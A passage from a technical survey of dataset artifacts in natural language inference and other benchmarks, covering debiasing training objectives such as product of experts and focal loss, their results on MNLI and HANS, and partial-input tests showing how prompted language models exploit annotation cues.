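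Hypothesis-only classifiers score about 42% on WANLI and 82% on GPT-4's hypotheses. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the classifiers, the amounts of training data and the source corpora differ, but it is hard to attribute the gap to those differences alone. GPT-4 wrote each hypothesis for a label it already had, as SNLI's workers did, whereas WANLI's workers chose the label after reading the finished pair. Choosing the label afterward weakens the link between a writer's habits and the label, but doesn't remove it, because GPT-3 was still imitating examples that shared a label. Anyone who generates data this way therefore has to run the partial-input baseline on the premises as well as the hypotheses.

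## Changing the training objective instead of the data

Writing new examples costs money and can introduce new cues. Another group of methods leaves the dataset as it is and changes the loss. Researchers first train a classifier, called the bias model, on limited input, such as the hypothesis alone or a few overlap features, so that it can learn little except the shortcut. They then train the main model with a loss that discounts what the bias model already predicts. At test time they use the main model alone.

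### Product of experts

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each label, then rescale the products so that they add up to 1. This is a product of experts, and in logarithms it is

p_combined = softmax(log p_main + log p_bias)

where softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. Training lowers the loss of the combined prediction but changes only the main model's parameters.

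Suppose there are three labels and the main model gives each a probability of 1/3. The combined prediction is then the same as the bias model's. The table compares an example that the shortcut gets right with one that it gets wrong. The last two rows show how strongly training pushes up the main model's score for the correct label. The strength of this push is 1 minus the correct label's probability in the loss.

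| | Bias model gives the correct label 0.9 | Bias model gives the correct label 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, ordinary training | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Loss, product of experts | 0.11 | 3.00 |
| Push, ordinary training | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Push, product of experts | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Ordinary training gives equal weight to an example the shortcut gets right and one it gets wrong, while training the product of the main model and a bias model relies mostly on the one it gets wrong. Using the product also removes the main model's reason to learn the shortcut. In the earlier case, 90 of 100 training examples with some feature share one of two labels, so ordinary training gives an undecided model a net push of 40 towards that label. If a bias model already gives the label a probability of 0.9, the 90 examples with that label push the main model's weight for the feature up by 90 × 0.1 = 9, and the other ten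 push it down by 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the weight stays at zero.

He, Zha and Wang (2019) independently arrived at the same loss in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. They add the main model's scores to the bias model's before applying softmax, so the main model has to learn the residual, the part of the label that the bias model cannot predict. Adding scores is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so residual fitting and the product of experts differ mainly in the choice of bias model.

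He and colleagues tested the method by adding a label name to the start of each SNLI hypothesis. In the training data, the name was the correct label at a chosen rate and random otherwise. In the test data, it was always random. At a rate of 90%, ordinary training lost about 20 points of accuracy, while residual fitting with a hypothesis-only bias model lost no more than about 5. But at 100%, the bias model was always right, so the main model had nothing left to learn. In SNLI, "nobody" predicts its label almost as reliably, so for that word the method is limited by the same lack of variety as reweighting.

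The product also assumes that, for a given label, the shortcut feature carries no information about the rest of the text. Clark and colleagues tested a case where this is false. They added a token that usually revealed the label to the start of MNLI hypotheses, and a second token to the end that showed whether the first was reliable. The bias model saw only the first token. When the second token marked the first as random, the main model had learned to cancel out the bias model's expected answer, so it gave the label indicated by the first token an average probability of 22.5%, compared with about 33% for an unbiased model.

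Clark and colleagues' remedy, the learned mixin, multiplies log p_bias by a factor that the main model computes for each example. In this test, the factor dropped to zero whenever the first token was unreliable, and accuracy on data with random tokens rose from 71.9% to 75.8%. A model trained on random tokens scored 78.9%. However, the main model can set the factor near zero for every example and learn the shortcut itself. They add a penalty to discourage this, but someone has to choose its strength.

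### Weighting the loss of each example

A simpler method multiplies each example's loss by 1 − p_bias, where p_bias is now the probability that the bias model gives to the correct label. In the case of the 100 examples, the 90 usual-label examples get a weight of 0.1 each and the other ten get 0.9, so both groups have a total weight of 9 and the feature no longer predicts the label. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, generalise this to the debiased focal loss:

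loss = −(1 − p_bias)^γ × log p_main

Here p_main is the main model's probability for the correct label, and γ controls how strongly the loss down-weights examples that the shortcut predicts correctly. Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary training, and γ = 1 gives the simple reweighting above. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues default to γ = 2. For the 100 examples, that gives the usual-label group a total weight of 0.9 and the other group 8.1, which reverses the correlation instead of removing it.

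Overcorrecting in this way can make a model much less accurate. When He et al. deleted every MNLI training example that a bias model based on overlap and negation got right, BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 51.7%. Its scores on HANS were close to those of a classifier that always answers "non-entailment".

The weights also don't depend on how the bias model divides the remaining probability between the two incorrect labels. Clark and colleagues added a token to MNLI that almost always ruled out one of the three labels but didn't indicate which of the other two was correct. The bias model gave the correct label a probability of about 0.5 in nearly every example, so the weights were nearly equal, and reweighting raised accuracy only from 68.1% to 70.4%. The product of experts, which uses all three probabilities, reached 77.3%.

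Worst-group training does not need a bias model. Its best-known form is Group DRO, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. It sorts the training examples into groups by label and feature, such as entailments with a negation, and reduces the loss of the group with the highest loss instead of the average over all examples. If a classifier relies on negation to predict contradiction, its loss on entailments with a negation will be high, and training will focus on that group until the classifier improves on it. The method requires someone to name the feature and record it for every training example.

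### When nobody has named the shortcut

In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) used a briefly trained copy of the main model as the bias model. They assumed that a network learns simple cues first. To check this, they appended a code number to 30% of MNLI's hypotheses and made it match the label in 60% to 90% of those cases. Early in training, BERT scored 100% on test examples with the right code and almost 0% on examples with a wrong one.

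For MNLI, they train the copy for three passes over only 2,000 examples. They chose these numbers so that the copy would be right on 60% to 70% of the remaining training examples and give most of its answers a probability above 0.9. They then use its predictions in reweighting, product of experts or confidence regularisation. Confidence regularisation trains the main model to match an ordinary classifier's predictions, but with less certainty on examples where the copy gives the correct answer a high probability.

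Ten such copies scored 72% to 77% on pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier got right and 48% to 50% on the rest. The gap was similar when a word-overlap classifier was used to split the pairs. Another copy learned nothing, but such a failure is easy to spot because accuracy is at chance level. The gaps suggest that the copies pick up both kinds of cue, although pairs that a simple classifier gets wrong are also harder for other reasons. Like AFLite, the method also discounts some useful examples just because they are easy.

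To recover some of that loss, Utama and colleagues gradually flatten the bias model's probabilities during training, a step they call annealing. With the mild setting they used, the main model kept most of its gains. When they flattened the probabilities completely by the end, its scores on PAWS fell to the level of ordinary training, so a model can still pick up a shortcut late in training.

A model with a weak architecture can replace the briefly trained copy as the bias model. He and colleagues tested one that adds up word embeddings and ignores word order. Training with it lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by only 2.4 points, but lowered the accuracy of a simpler network that also ignores word order from 72.2% to 56.3%. The bias model had already learned most of what that network could learn, so the main model has to be clearly more capable than the bias model.

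### Results on MNLI and HANS

All results in the table are for BERT-base trained on MNLI. The first two studies used bias models built on word overlap, while Utama and colleagues used the briefly trained copy.

| Study | Training | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Ordinary | 84.2 | 62.4 |
| | Reweighting | 83.5 | 69.2 |
| | Product of experts | 83.0 | 67.9 |
| | Learned mixin | 84.3 | 64.0 |
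| | Learned mixin with penalty, tuned on HANS | 84.0 | 66.2 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Ordinary | 84.5 | 61.9 |
| | Product of experts | 84.2 | 66.3 |
| | Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 84.0 | 69.3 |
| | Debiased focal loss, γ = 3, tuned on HANS | 82.8 | 72.0 |
| Utama and colleagues | Ordinary | 84.5 | 61.5 |
| | Product of experts, briefly trained copy | 80.7 | 68.5 |
| | The same with annealing | 81.9 | 66.8 |

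The product of experts raised accuracy on HANS by four to seven points in all three studies, and simple reweighting did at least as well in Clark and colleagues' experiments. HANS scores vary a lot between runs of the same method, but Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues averaged four runs, and the debiased focal loss gained them 7.4 points, well above the standard deviation of 1.9 for ordinary training. Accuracy on MNLI fell by about a point or less when the bias model targeted overlap, and by nearly four points when the bias model was the briefly trained copy.

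Better pretraining helps more than any of these losses. RoBERTa-base reached 74.1% on HANS with ordinary training in the experiments by Tu and colleagues.

He et al. report larger gains, but they measure them in F1 scores, which are not comparable with the accuracies above. With their overlap-based bias model, BERT's F1 for the non-entailments in HANS rose from 7.8 to 70.9 on lexical overlap, from 0.4 to 41.2 on subsequences and from 11.9 to 61.0 on constituents. They trained the debiased BERT for eight passes over the data and the ordinary BERT for four. Longer ordinary training also raises HANS accuracy, so some of the improvement may come from the extra passes.

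A large gain on the unusual-label examples can also come with losses elsewhere. In Utama and colleagues' question-pair experiments, the product of experts with a briefly trained copy of the model raised F1 on PAWS non-duplicates from 17.6 to 69.4, but lowered it from 48.7 to 44.1 on PAWS duplicates and from 87.9 to 77.4 on ordinary QQP duplicates. The model was probably predicting "not a duplicate" too often.

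### Whether the gains depend on tuning

Researchers who choose settings by their HANS scores are no longer measuring how a model handles an unforeseen test. Clark and colleagues chose the strength of their penalty on the test sets and call this an important caveat. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did the same with γ, trying five values. Tuning lowered their MNLI score by another 1.2 points and raised their gain on HANS from 7.4 to 10.1 points, so most of that gain did not depend on tuning. Utama and colleagues chose all their settings using only training data, and their gains on HANS were about as large as those of the methods that target overlap.

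Knowledge of the challenge set can also enter through the bias model. The features that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues gave theirs include the three rules that HANS tests. When they replaced it with a hypothesis-only bias model, accuracy on HANS was 60.4% with the product of experts and 60.6% with the focal loss, slightly below the 61.9% of ordinary training. Debiasing against hypothesis cues did help on the MNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, by 1.7 and 1.4 points. Using both bias models together helped on both tests. (The hypothesis-only bias model of He and colleagues did improve HANS scores, but their longer training makes that result hard to interpret.)

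Results on Adversarial SQuAD show the value of such knowledge more directly. The distracting sentences in its passages never repeat a pronoun or number from the question. Clark and colleagues built a general bias model that picks the sentence sharing the most distinctive words with the question, and a tailored one that does the same but skips pronouns and numbers. On one version of the test, the product of experts raised F1 from 42.5 to 44.4 with the general model and to 47.2 with the tailored one.

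The gains are much smaller on datasets that were not designed to defeat a particular shortcut. Utama and colleagues tested their MNLI models on four other NLI datasets without further tuning. Confidence regularisation aimed at overlap helped on two and hurt slightly on the other two, for an average gain of 0.4 points. With the briefly trained copy, it helped on all four, by an average of 1.1 points. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained on SNLI and report gains of 0.2 to 3.8 points on ten datasets from other sources. However, they chose the strength of debiasing for each dataset using its development set, and ordinary training had no comparable setting to adjust. Some of the smaller gains could come from that choice alone.

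### A study of SNLI from April 2026

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) applied the idea to all of SNLI with ELECTRA-small, a pretrained network of 14 million parameters. The bias model is the same network given only the hypothesis, and the main model trains for two passes over 549,367 pairs.

Debiasing lowered test accuracy from 89.3% to 89.1%, a difference of about 20 pairs. The share of test pairs on which the main model and the bias model gave the same answer fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. On 150 test pairs that contain a negation and have high word overlap, accuracy was 78.9% with ordinary training and 82.7% with debiasing, a difference of about six pairs.

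Despite its title, the study does not use the product formula. It weights the loss on each example by

1/(c^λ + ε)

where c is the highest probability that the bias model gives to any label, λ is 1.5 and ε is a small constant. This weight does not depend on whether the bias model is right. An SNLI entailment with "nobody" in the hypothesis would get the same low weight as the contradictions, although it is exactly the kind of example that a product of experts emphasises. The word's label shares would stay as skewed as before, and all pairs containing it would count for less.

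Mathew also reports the accuracy of the hypothesis-only model inconsistently, as 57.7% in the text and 45.8% in the table of results. The 57.7% figure cannot be right for the model used to measure agreement, because two models that are right on 57.7% and 89.1% of the same pairs must both be right, and therefore agree, on at least 46.8% of them, which is more than the reported 45.0%. Both accuracy figures are far below the 67% to 70% that earlier hypothesis-only models reached on SNLI, so this bias model missed many of the known cues. Mathew describes λ = 1.5 as the best setting, but the comparison of different values is labelled as simulated, and the study has no results on HANS. The study is therefore weak evidence that the product of experts works on SNLI.

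### Irrelevant and necessary cues

Joshi and colleagues tested whether debiasing has the same effect on a cue that a good model can ignore as on one that it needs. The irrelevant cue was again "!!". They added it to MNLI hypotheses so that a quarter of the examples had it and 90% of those were labeled neutral. The necessary cues were negation and word overlap.

One experiment balanced the labels within groups of examples, trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on the other. When the groups differed in whether the text contained "!!", the model did about equally well on both. When they differed in word overlap between the two sentences, a model trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments, even though overlap had not predicted the label in its training data. Balancing removes the correlation but does not teach the model the knowledge that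 the other group requires. A high-overlap entailment may require knowing that "the whole week" means "the entire week", while a low-overlap one may require knowing that northern Canada is cold.

They also tried to erase each cue from the network's internal representation of a text by repeatedly finding and removing a direction that reveals the cue. Erasing "!!" hardly affected accuracy. After about 300 rounds, word overlap became hard to detect, and accuracy on high-overlap non-entailments dropped sharply. Erasing negation also eventually lowered accuracy. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues cite a similar failure on SNLI. Earlier researchers had trained a network so that its representation would not help a hypothesis-only classifier, and its accuracy on the hard subset fell by 2.6 points. With the same network, the product of experts raised accuracy by 4.8 points.

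The losses in this section leave the cue in the input and change only what the model gains by relying on it. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that debiasing can even make the cue easier to detect inside the model. Joshi and colleagues repeated the measurement for both types of cue. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's representation whether the cue is present, and computed a compression score, which is higher when the cue is easier to extract.

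| Training | Negation | Word overlap | "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.6 | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Balanced subsample | 2.6 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 2.8 | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 2.9 | 3.9 | 48.5 |
| Worst-group training (Group DRO) | 2.8 | 4.7 | 14.7 |

No method made negation or overlap harder for a probe to extract. Joshi and colleagues explain that a model has to represent the "not" to understand "not good", so a probe can recover it. Balancing and worst-group training made "!!" much harder to extract, as expected, since "!!" is useless once it no longer predicts the label. Their explanation does not account for why the product of experts had little effect on "!!" and the focal loss had none.

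An experiment by Joshi and colleagues with artificial sequences of ten symbols supports the distinction. In one task, the label depended only on whether the first two symbols matched. In the other, the label was reversed if the sequence contained the symbol 2. As the researchers weakened the correlation between the symbol 2 and the label, the symbol became harder to extract in the first task but stayed easy to extract in the second. Finding negation in a debiased NLI model with a probe is therefore not evidence that debiasing failed. Testing whether it failed requires measuring the model's accuracy on examples where relying on negation would give the wrong label.

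## Cues in benchmarks for language models that were not fine-tuned on them

Filtering, reweighting, editing and debiasing losses all change how a classifier trains on a labelled dataset. Most users of a large language model skip that training and describe the task in a prompt, for example by giving a premise and a hypothesis and asking for "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". A model used this way has not been fine-tuned on MNLI's training pairs, so it has had less opportunity to learn that negation goes with contradiction in that dataset. But the cues are still in the test items, and the model may have learned the same associations elsewhere. It may also score well because it memorized the test items or learned the answers from other texts.

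### Deleting words that a reader needs

One way to look for cues is to delete information that a person would need and see how accurate the model remains. Without its nouns, the pair "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and "Some men are playing a sport" becomes "A with multiple playing" and "Some are playing a". In earlier experiments, fine-tuned classifiers stayed fairly accurate on such pairs, although people found many of them difficult or impossible to label. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) repeated the test with eight language models on MNLI and on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), whose hypotheses people wrote to fool trained models.

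They measure the share of above-chance performance that a model retains:

R = 100 × (s_altered − c)/(s_clean − c)

s_clean and s_altered are the scores on the original and altered items, and c is the score from guessing, which is 33.3% with three labels. OLMo 3 32B, a model with public pretraining data, scores 90.8% on MNLI and 73.3% without nouns. It keeps 40.0 of its 57.5 points above chance, so R is 70%.

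Altering the text also makes language models favour one answer. When nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items, compared with 52% on the originals. A model that favours one answer can still give the correct label a higher score than that label usually gets. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore subtract each answer's average score over all items before picking the highest. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.2 for "neutral" and −2.0 for "contradiction", and one item gets −0.5 and −1.2. "Neutral" has the higher raw score, but after subtraction the scores are −0.3 and +0.8, so the answer becomes "contradiction". The correction doesn't use the true labels, and it raises DeepSeek's R on MNLI from 22% to 49%.

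The table gives R without nouns. The ANLI figures are averages over its three rounds.

| System | MNLI accuracy (%) | MNLI, R (%) | ANLI accuracy (%) | ANLI, R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
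| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

The systems that answer directly retain 36–72% on MNLI and 14–29% on ANLI. Both the fine-tuned classifier and the prompted models retain more on MNLI than on ANLI, and the two sizes of OLMo hardly differ on MNLI. With all the words shuffled, the six language models with corrected scores also retain more on MNLI (32–52%) than on ANLI (2–26%).

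Training on the dataset still makes some difference. RoBERTa's accuracy on noun-free MNLI pairs rose from 72.8% to 77.7% when its training pairs also lacked nouns. OLMo 3 32B retained 72% with five solved examples in its prompt, whether or not those examples had nouns.

The contrast between the two datasets fits the idea that MNLI contains cues that survive the deletion, but does not establish it. ANLI's premises are mostly longer passages, and its questions may depend more on names and other nouns. Weak hypothesis cues also can't fully explain the ANLI results, because when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the entire premise, Muse Glimmer, GPT-4o and DeepSeek retained more on ANLI (32–37%) than on MNLI (17–29%). Many ANLI premises come from Wikipedia, so these models may know some of the facts without reading them.

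### Memory of the test items

MNLI has been online for years, so the models could have been pretrained on its test items and recognised them even with the nouns removed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in three ways.

They first hid one word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to supply it. The model supplied the right word in 43–70% of cases on the sentence-pair tasks, but often by copying it from the other sentence. When the word occurred nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 23–35% and was about the same for MNLI and ANLI. They then measured how much probability the models gave to each item's least likely tokens, which should be higher for familiar text. For OLMo 3 32B, it was highest on the first two rounds of ANLI. Finally, they searched the public pretraining data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, for 13-word sequences from each item. They found matches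 for 72% and 71% of the premises in those two ANLI rounds, but for only 21% of the premises in MNLI. In both datasets, they found matches for only 1–4% of the long hypotheses.

If familiarity with the premise helped, ANLI should therefore have been the more robust dataset. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also compared items with found and unfound premises within each dataset, across four models, four test sets and five alterations. Of these 80 comparisons, seven had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, with effects in both directions, and chance would produce about four. But a premise copied from Wikipedia doesn't contain the hypothesis or the label, so these comparisons are weak evidence about whether the models memorized complete items. The search also missed paraphrases and found too few hypotheses for a reliable comparison.

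### Which words carry the cues

Under the alternative explanation, however, items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right should lose less accuracy when nouns are removed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis call these the easy items. On MNLI, removing nouns lowered OLMo 3 32B's accuracy by 7.5 points less on easy items than on the rest, and removing the premise lowered it by 18.1 points less. The smaller OLMo and Qwen showed the same pattern. The pattern reversed when only nouns and verbs were kept, and easy items lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more than the rest. This reversal fits the cue explanation because keeping only nouns and verbs removes "not", "no" and "never".

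Talman and Chatzikyriakidis describe the reversal as an effect of removing function words, but the alteration also removes adjectives and adverbs. On MNLI, the four open-weight models retained 30–38% when only nouns and verbs were kept, and 68–77% when adjectives and adverbs were kept too. Determiners and prepositions therefore matter much less than the term "function words" suggests. English taggers usually count "not" and "never" as adverbs, and deleting only adverbs hurt these models more on MNLI (R of 73–77%) than on ANLI (82–84%).

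A drop in accuracy when "not" is removed doesn't by itself show that a model uses a shortcut, because negation often determines the correct label. Comparing easy items with the others gives better evidence, but the predicted pattern was clear in only three models. Muse Glimmer showed it for only some alterations, and GPT-4o, contrary to the prediction, lost 9.2 points more on easy items than on the others when nouns were removed.

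### 368 items that no model had seen

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new test items to rule out memory of existing ones. They took sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write hypotheses for each label in two styles. One style followed MNLI's instructions and examples, and the other avoided known cues such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs, and only pairs with the intended label were kept. This left 168 items in MNLI's style and 148 without the known cues, plus 52 pairs made from successive versions of Wikipedia articles. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI scored 65.5% on the MNLI-style items and 41.9% on the items without the known cues.

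All eight models scored at least 93% on both styles before any deletion. The table shows how much they retained afterwards.

| Model | No nouns, MNLI style (%) | No nouns, cue-free (%) | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style (%) | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
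| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

When nouns are removed, every model retains more of its performance on the items in MNLI's style. When only nouns and verbs are kept, every model tested this way retains more on the cue-free items. Memorization of the items can't explain these differences. Subject matter is also a less likely explanation here than for the contrast between MNLI and ANLI, because both styles use premises from the same source.

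Some differences are small. DeepSeek's four-point lead without nouns, for example, corresponds to only a few items. All eight models were tested on the same items, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight independent results would be. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, and most items had a single annotator.

The cues account for only part of the performance that the models retain when nouns are removed. Even on the cue-free items, the models keep 37–57% of their above-chance performance, well above the 14–29% they keep on ANLI. The remaining words may be enough to label many of these easy pairs correctly, or the items may contain other cues that the instructions didn't exclude.

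Testing a model on new items also can't show where it learned a cue. A model that saw MNLI's training pairs during pretraining or instruction tuning could have learned the annotators' habits from them without remembering any test item. The hosted models' training data are unknown, so "not fine-tuned on MNLI" means only that the experimenters didn't fine-tune them on it.

### The model that reasons first

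Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, is the exception to the contrast between the two datasets. Without nouns, it retains almost as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%). Talman and Chatzikyriakidis urge caution because this is one model, tested on the first 400 items of each task, and it returns no answer scores, so they could not correct for a preferred answer. That correction more than doubled DeepSeek's R on MNLI, so Grok's MNLI figure could be too low. They write that every other system retains at least twice as much on MNLI as on ANLI, but Mistral Large 3, which they also scored without the correction, retains 36% on MNLI and 23% on ANLI.

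Grok did show the usual pattern on the new items. When the nouns were removed, its score fell 22.7 points less on the MNLI-style items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right than on the others. So reasoning didn't stop Grok from benefiting from the cues, but one model isn't enough to tell whether reasoning systems in general avoid this pattern.

### Answers from world knowledge

A language model can also answer correctly without part of the input because it has already learned the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this with 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that supplies evidence for each question. A simple classifier that read only the questions did no better on recent test sets than always choosing the most common answer, so the wording offered little help. Yet without the evidence, five language models kept 64–89% of their above-chance AUC. On MNLI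 without premises, the same models kept 26–51%.

Biomedical knowledge is the most likely reason models can answer BioASQ questions without the evidence. A doctor might answer many of them that way too, and we wouldn't call that an artifact. But a high score doesn't establish that a model can draw conclusions from the passages it is given.

### Multiple choice without the question

The same ambiguity arises in multiple-choice tests when researchers show a model the answer options without the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested four open-weight models this way on HellaSwag and two tests of factual knowledge, ARC (school science) and MMLU (57 subjects). The prompts included five to 25 solved examples. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer position. The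 highest score was 58.5%, for LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag. People wrote the correct endings in HellaSwag and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style are a likely cue.

To test for memory, Balepur and colleagues restored the question but made the options useless, for example by printing the correct answer four times. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could then beat the baseline, and the models hardly ever beat it. They also had the models judge each option separately. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all the options together, so they must have been comparing options as well as recognising individual options that sounded right.

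A model might also infer the hidden question from the options. In one experiment, models first wrote a question to fit the options and then answered it. On ARC and MMLU, they scored about as well as with the options alone. In 43 cases where LLaMA-2 wrote an answerable question and chose the correct option, 42% of its questions had the same meaning as the hidden one. None had the same wording, which makes exact recall unlikely. Inferring the question accounts for only some of the successes.

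Newer models explain their choices, but the explanations may not be the real reasons. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models on ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC without seeing the questions. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of 36 model–benchmark combinations when the models saw the question, but in only 15 when they didn't.

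In their written reasoning, models recalled facts about the options, eliminated false statements, looked for a common property or guessed the question. They also used shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. When models guessed the question on ARC, the guess matched the hidden question 83% of the time if their answer was right and 9% if it was wrong. The 2025 study concludes that success without the question is not always a flaw. However, its prompts told models to use any strategy necessary, so it shows what they can do without the question but not how they answer when they can see it.

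Prompting also finds fewer cues than training does. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B to choose among the options without seeing the question. On MMLU-Pro, a version of MMLU with ten options, it reached 41%, compared with 23% when only prompted. Without the question, prompted models do worse on GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag selected to reduce such problems, than on HellaSwag itself. But the fine-tuned model did better on GoldenSwag, scoring 93% compared with 87% on HellaSwag. A prompted model can therefore score low without the question even on a benchmark that contains strong cues.

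### A law exam filtered with one model

In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) examined 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's official exam for appellate judges. Given only the answer options, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 38.3% over eight orderings of them. It answered 1,419 items correctly in all eight orderings, while guessing would produce 0.2 such items. Ovcharov then applied a form of adversarial filtering, removing every item Haiku got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20.4%, but GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5%.

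A preference for one answer position can be mistaken for knowledge in such a test. Llama 3.1 8B answered "A" for 92% of the items and scored 29.2%, mostly because "A" is correct more often than any other letter. Ovcharov corrected for this by placing the correct answer in each position in turn and averaging the four scores. If a model answers "A" 92% of the time regardless of the content, it scores 92% when "A" is correct, and its scores in the other three arrangements add up to 8%, so its average is 25%. After the correction, GPT-5.6 scored 26.5 points above chance and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0, while 14 of the 18 models were within 3.1 points of chance.

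It is unclear whether GPT-5.6 relied on artifacts. In one item, the correct option is "perform minor everyday transactions" and a wrong one is "perform various everyday transactions". The civil code doesn't use the second phrase, so someone who knows the code could choose correctly without reading the question. Picking options whose opening words occur in Ukrainian legislation gave only 12.8% accuracy, so the models must have used more than exact matches with the legislation. Ovcharov suggests that they recognise plausible law.

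The form of the options can prevent models from answering without the question. LEXam, another legal benchmark, uses options such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question, and models do no better than chance when they see only the options. Other remedies hide the options, at least at first. Chandak and colleagues have the model write its own answer and a second model compare it with the correct one. For one model's answers to difficult mathematics problems, this method's agreement with an automatic check of correctness was 0.97, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.26 for multiple-choice scoring. Part of that gap arises because recognising an answer is easier than producing it. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that multiple choice remained a good guide to performance as long as the models reasoned only before seeing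 the options.

### Surface cues in truthfulness benchmarks

The current version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, pairs each question with one true and one false answer. Before cleaning TruthfulQA in September 2026, Namjoo and colleagues trained a classifier on only their six surface features, and the classifier got most of its information from negation. The word "nothing" occurs in 61 true answers and no false ones, because the true answer to a question about a superstition is often that nothing happens.

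The cleaning method removes the pair that most strengthens the overall pattern, retrains the six-feature classifier, and repeats until its AUC is at most 0.53. It then restores any pairs that don't raise the AUC above that limit. The table compares the result with the full dataset, a random subset, and a subset chosen by AFLite.

| Pairs | Number | Six-feature accuracy (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
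| All of TruthfulQA | 790 | 68.9 | 0.715 |
| Random subset | 476 | 69.2 | 0.715 |
| Chosen by AFLite | 476 | 58.1 | 0.603 |
| Cleaned | 476 | 52.2 | 0.528 |

The cleaned set scores better than AFLite partly because the method optimises the same measure that the table reports. Namjoo and colleagues therefore trained nine classifiers on representations from existing language models and tested them on 131 new pairs with reversed cues, so that the false answer had the negation. Training on the cleaned pairs instead of the full set raised accuracy for eight of the nine, significantly for five. With SmolLM2, for example, accuracy rose from 42.7% to 63.4%. On 131 pairs with natural wording, accuracy did not change significantly for any of the nine.

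These classifiers were trained on TruthfulQA, so the improvement doesn't show that prompted models use its cues. For 14 prompted models, Namjoo and colleagues report only how similarly the full and cleaned sets rank them. The rank correlation was 0.915, which is within the normal range for random subsets of the same size (average 0.961). Without each model's accuracy on both sets, we can't tell how much the cues raised the models' scores.

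### What carries over from fine-tuned classifiers

All eight models did better on noun-free items when those items had MNLI's cues, which is good evidence that annotation cues can help a model that was not fine-tuned on the dataset. But partial-input success is as ambiguous for language models as it was for fine-tuned classifiers, because the models that benefited from cues also scored 93–98% on the intact cue-free items, so they could draw the inference without cues. Ovcharov's results also extend an earlier finding that adversarial filtering with one model mainly removes the items that are easy for that model.

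The explanation of how a classifier learns a shortcut applies less well to prompted models. A fine-tuned network follows the label counts in its training set, which is why the z-test could predict some of its behaviour. A prompted model's associations come from pretraining and later tuning, and none of these studies tests whether the words with the highest z in MNLI are the ones that affect its predictions. The remedies are also untested on prompted models. Reweighting, edited examples and debiasing losses all need a training set with known labels, and a user who only writes prompts has no such set to change.

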